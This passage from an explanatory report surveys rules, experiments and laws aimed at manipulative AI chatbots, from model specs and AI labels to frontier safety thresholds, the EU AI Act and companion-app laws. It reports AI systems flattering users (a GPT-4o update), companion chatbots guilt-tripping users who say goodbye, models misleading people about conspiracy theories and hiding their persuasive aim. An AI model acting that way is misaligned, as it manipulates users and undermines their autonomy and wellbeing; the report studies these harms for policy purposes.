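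Some developers publish such rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes a commitment not to let anyone use them for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including supporting human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found these basic commitments unchanged. The new version discusses a user about to send an angry email they might regret. The model may point this out and help the user reflect, but it should leave the decision to them.

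Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that models follow it. OpenAI already had a published rule against sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users and fuelled their anger. *SpecEval* (2025) used a judge model to score how well answers from 16 models, made by six developers, followed published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's but did worse on avoiding political manipulation.

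These scores are a useful but limited check. In the main results, the same model wrote and graded the answers, so if it failed to identify a guilt trip while writing, it might also miss it while grading. An audit of written answers also can't show whether the model would wear down a lonely user over several months.

### Changing the product

A company could also limit the length of its chatbot's replies. AI lost its lead over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed its replies and kept them to about 55 words. But such a limit would irritate users who want a detailed answer about a contract or a spreadsheet, so it makes sense only for chatbots built to persuade, and a campaign that runs one has no reason to weaken it. A limit would also do little about emotional pressure, which can be as brief as "I exist solely for you, remember?"

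Changing how companion apps respond when users leave is more promising. The chatbot could say goodbye back and then stop, as Flourish did in the audit of farewells. A regulator could check this cheaply by creating accounts, saying goodbye a few hundred times and reading the replies. Companies have mixed incentives to make this change voluntarily, because guilt-inducing pleas seem to put customers off, but hints that they will miss something don't.

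Some companies have restricted their products for minors. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. Such a restriction works only if the company knows who is under 18. A teenager can enter a false date of birth, and stricter checks require adults as well as minors to submit identity documents or face scans. The case for these limits rests more on caution than on experiments, because researchers could hardly justify exposing children to a manipulative companion to measure the harm.

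### Labels and warnings

Many proposed rules would require companies to label AI-written text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Support differed by only 0.1 points between the AI-label and no-label groups (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), although 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

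Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people disliked vaccine messages more when these were labeled as AI-generated. In another, people were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know where the advice came from. Labels may therefore matter more for some kinds of message than for others. Gallegos and colleagues used messages that relied on evidence and expert opinion, which people may accept from any source. They suggest that an AI label might do more to weaken a personal, human-sounding appeal. If so, the existing experiments could underestimate how much a label weakens emotional appeals.

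People in a live conversation with a chatbot usually already know that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the information around it differed. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label, and a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated made no real difference (13.1 points). At least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI.

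A third group saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its aim. Opinions in this group moved by only 6.3 points. They were more aware of the attempt to persuade them and argued back more, but they weren't noticeably angrier. The warning worked about equally well whatever people had thought of the policy beforehand. It also made participants think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot.

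This is strong evidence that telling people what a chatbot is trying to do protects them better than telling them what it is. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test which part of the warning made it effective, and learning that a chatbot has been instructed to hide its aim would make anyone suspicious. People may also stop noticing such warnings once they see them every day. The chatbot also used facts rather than emotional appeals, and the study measured opinions rather than actions. In the petition experiments, effects on opinion were a poor guide to who would sign, so a warning that halves the change in opinion could reduce signatures by much more than half, or hardly at all.

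A warning also depends on honest disclosure of the chatbot's aim. A charity might disclose that its chatbot is meant to collect signatures, but a swindler wouldn't be honest about the aim. A company might not know what to disclose if its chatbot had learned from users' ratings to use guilt. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Their model is the EU's rules on political advertising, which require an advertisement to include its sponsor's name and an explanation of how it was targeted, but don't cover chatbots.

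### Correcting the record afterwards

Corrections sometimes work on people who have already been misled. After the conversations promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theories fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving people slightly more sceptical than they were at the start.

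These were close to ideal conditions for a correction, which came minutes after the deception, addressed the exact claims each person had heard, and reached everyone. Outside a study, somebody would have to discover the deception, find the victims and persuade them to sit through another conversation. A correction also needs a false claim to rebut, so it can expose an invented deadline more easily than it can undo a year of feeling responsible for a chatbot's happiness. It would usually come too late to prevent acts such as a bank transfer.

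People's reluctance to post may also limit this influence. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Three of the four models raised belief in the theories considerably, but the share of people willing to post in favour of them rose by at most 9 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. When the models argued against the theories, that share fell by 24 points. People seem more careful about what they say publicly than about what they believe privately, although nobody in the experiment actually posted anything.

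### Thresholds for releasing a model

The largest developers also publish frameworks describing which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to make severe additional harm reasonably likely. The company describes the threshold as exploratory.

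Google can still sell a model that reaches the threshold, but it would first have to add safeguards, such as monitoring and checks on users, and then write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In judging the risk, it may consider whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. This makes some sense, because withholding one of several similar models prevents little harm, but if every company reasoned this way, they would all settle for the weakest safeguards on the market.

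Google also sets an alert threshold at a lower level to give early warning. When a model reaches it, Google may change the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from dangerous. That may be reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but outsiders can't easily tell because Google's published results for Gemini 3.1 Pro don't give the threshold. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

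OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons such as biological agents, and models acting on their own. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, leaving it to the Model Spec, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quotes a critic who called this a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming, and an unnamed safety researcher who found it reasonable because persuasion is a vaguer risk than help with building a weapon and harder to test before release. Google DeepMind has since shown that such tests are possible, though the results are hard to interpret.

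European rules have since brought manipulation back into OpenAI's formal risk assessments. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to meet the code, therefore covers election interference, influence operations and other coordinated attempts to manipulate the public.

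The document sets three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI considers this area too new for such levels and prefers to monitor models after release. Monitoring suits influence operations, since the danger depends on who is using the model, but it can't measure how strongly the model affects people. The framework also focuses on severe harm, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. It wouldn't cover a companion app that caused millions of lonely people to lose a little sleep and money. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its older framework in August 2026. The revision came after a model approached a critical level of hacking ability and was unrelated to persuasion.

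### The European ban on manipulative AI

Everyday emotional pressure is mostly a matter for the law. Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Since August of that year, companies that break the ban have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only to systems that meet every part of its definition, so a companion app that answers every goodbye by saying how lonely it will be may not be covered.

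| What the ban on manipulative techniques requires | Does the lonely farewell qualify? |
|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably, as the plea plays on guilt and may deceive users about the chatbot's feelings |
| The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing an informed decision | Arguable, since many users see what the message is doing |
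| A decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made | Yes for some users, who stay longer than they would have |
| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Not from one farewell, possibly from hundreds |

The second and fourth conditions are difficult to meet. A user who recognises the guilt trip and stays out of politeness still has all the information needed to decide. As for harm, a plea of this kind kept people in the farewell experiment for only about 26 extra seconds, and nobody suffers significant harm in that time. But the Act's preamble says that harm can build up over time. A regulator might have a case if the same plea kept a depressed user awake night after night, or kept them paying for a subscription they couldn't afford. The preamble also says that the company need not have intended the harm, which matters when a model has learned a tactic in training.

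A second prohibition in the same article covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, so it could apply to a lonely farewell aimed at a child even if the plea was open. It does still require significant harm. Loneliness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities, so a lawyer would have to argue that it is part of a person's social situation.

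Regulators have sometimes found other laws easier to use. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the chatbot Replika, €5 million after finding that it had no proper legal basis for processing users' data and no effective age checks. The authority did not have to decide whether the chatbot had manipulated anyone to reach either finding.

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. A companion can still comply with this rule if it discloses that it is an AI and then says it will be lonely. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, such disclosure made no difference to persuasion.

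### Companion laws and consumer protection

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Companies must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

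California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide-prevention procedure. Companies must disclose that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might be misled. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. An earlier draft also covered rewards given at unpredictable intervals to keep people using an app, but legislators removed that part.

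Neither law forbids a chatbot from saying it will be lonely when a user says goodbye. The reminders may help a teenager put the phone down, but as a defence against emotional pressure they have the same weakness as labels.

China's internet regulator took a more direct approach in its draft rules for human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The rules prohibit emotional manipulation and designing services to make people dependent, and they require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Companies offering emotional companionship must provide an easy way to leave and must not obstruct users who want to go. A chatbot that ignored a goodbye or pleaded with the user to stay would seem to violate the ban on obstruction, even if nobody proved significant harm.

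In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without any law specific to AI. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. A chatbot that made users feel guilty about leaving would hardly meet this test if it only kept them chatting for a few extra seconds, since they can close the app, but the case would be stronger if the guilt kept them paying for months. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime service without clear consent and made cancelling difficult.

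The same month, the agency ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and how they make money from users' engagement. The agency uses such orders to gather information, and they are not accusations of breaking the law.

### Objections to stricter rules

The First Amendment limits what American lawmakers can do, because it protects emotional and one-sided speech by people. Courts have not settled whether it also protects what a chatbot writes. In 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage, and the case settled before the court decided the question. Legislators can avoid some of the difficulty by regulating conduct, for example by requiring a chatbot to stop when the user ends the conversation. Courts have also been fairly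 tolerant of rules that make sellers state plain facts, but a duty to publish a campaign's full instructions to its chatbot would be easier to challenge.

Strict rules could also do harm by suppressing useful appeals. Fear can get people vaccinated when a message offers a remedy they believe in, and a charity may have good reason to make donors feel pity. The EU's ban leaves most such appeals alone, because a vaccination or a small donation isn't a significant harm, and its preamble exempts legitimate medical treatment and ordinary lawful advertising. Warnings are less selective, and one that halves the effect of a manipulative campaign might also halve the effect of a vaccination campaign and make people think worse of the health service that ran it. A health service can reasonably accept these losses, since it depends less than a swindler does on people not knowing its aims.

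Laws against manipulation can name specific tactics. This helps because companies complain, with some justification, that "manipulation" is too vague a word to design a product around, and philosophers disagree about its meaning. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already bans traders from telling customers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger unless they buy something. The ban applies whether or not anyone was harmed. Lawmakers could similarly ban chatbots from claiming that they will suffer if the user leaves. Companies can get around specific rules, for example by replacing pleas with hints, so a general prohibition is still useful as a backstop.

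Models that anyone can download are the hardest problem. Whoever runs one can delete the accuracy instruction, the reminders and the polite goodbye, and can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything. Company rules and release thresholds don't constrain such a person, but the law does, at least in principle, since Article 5 covers people who use a manipulative system as well as those who sell it. Anyone who wants a mass audience also needs advertising accounts, phone numbers or a place in an app store, and the companies that provide those can cut them off without seeing the model. Fraud is harder to stop this way, because a scammer can hide in another country and make a living from a hundred victims. Banks can still delay an unusual transfer and ask the customer about it.
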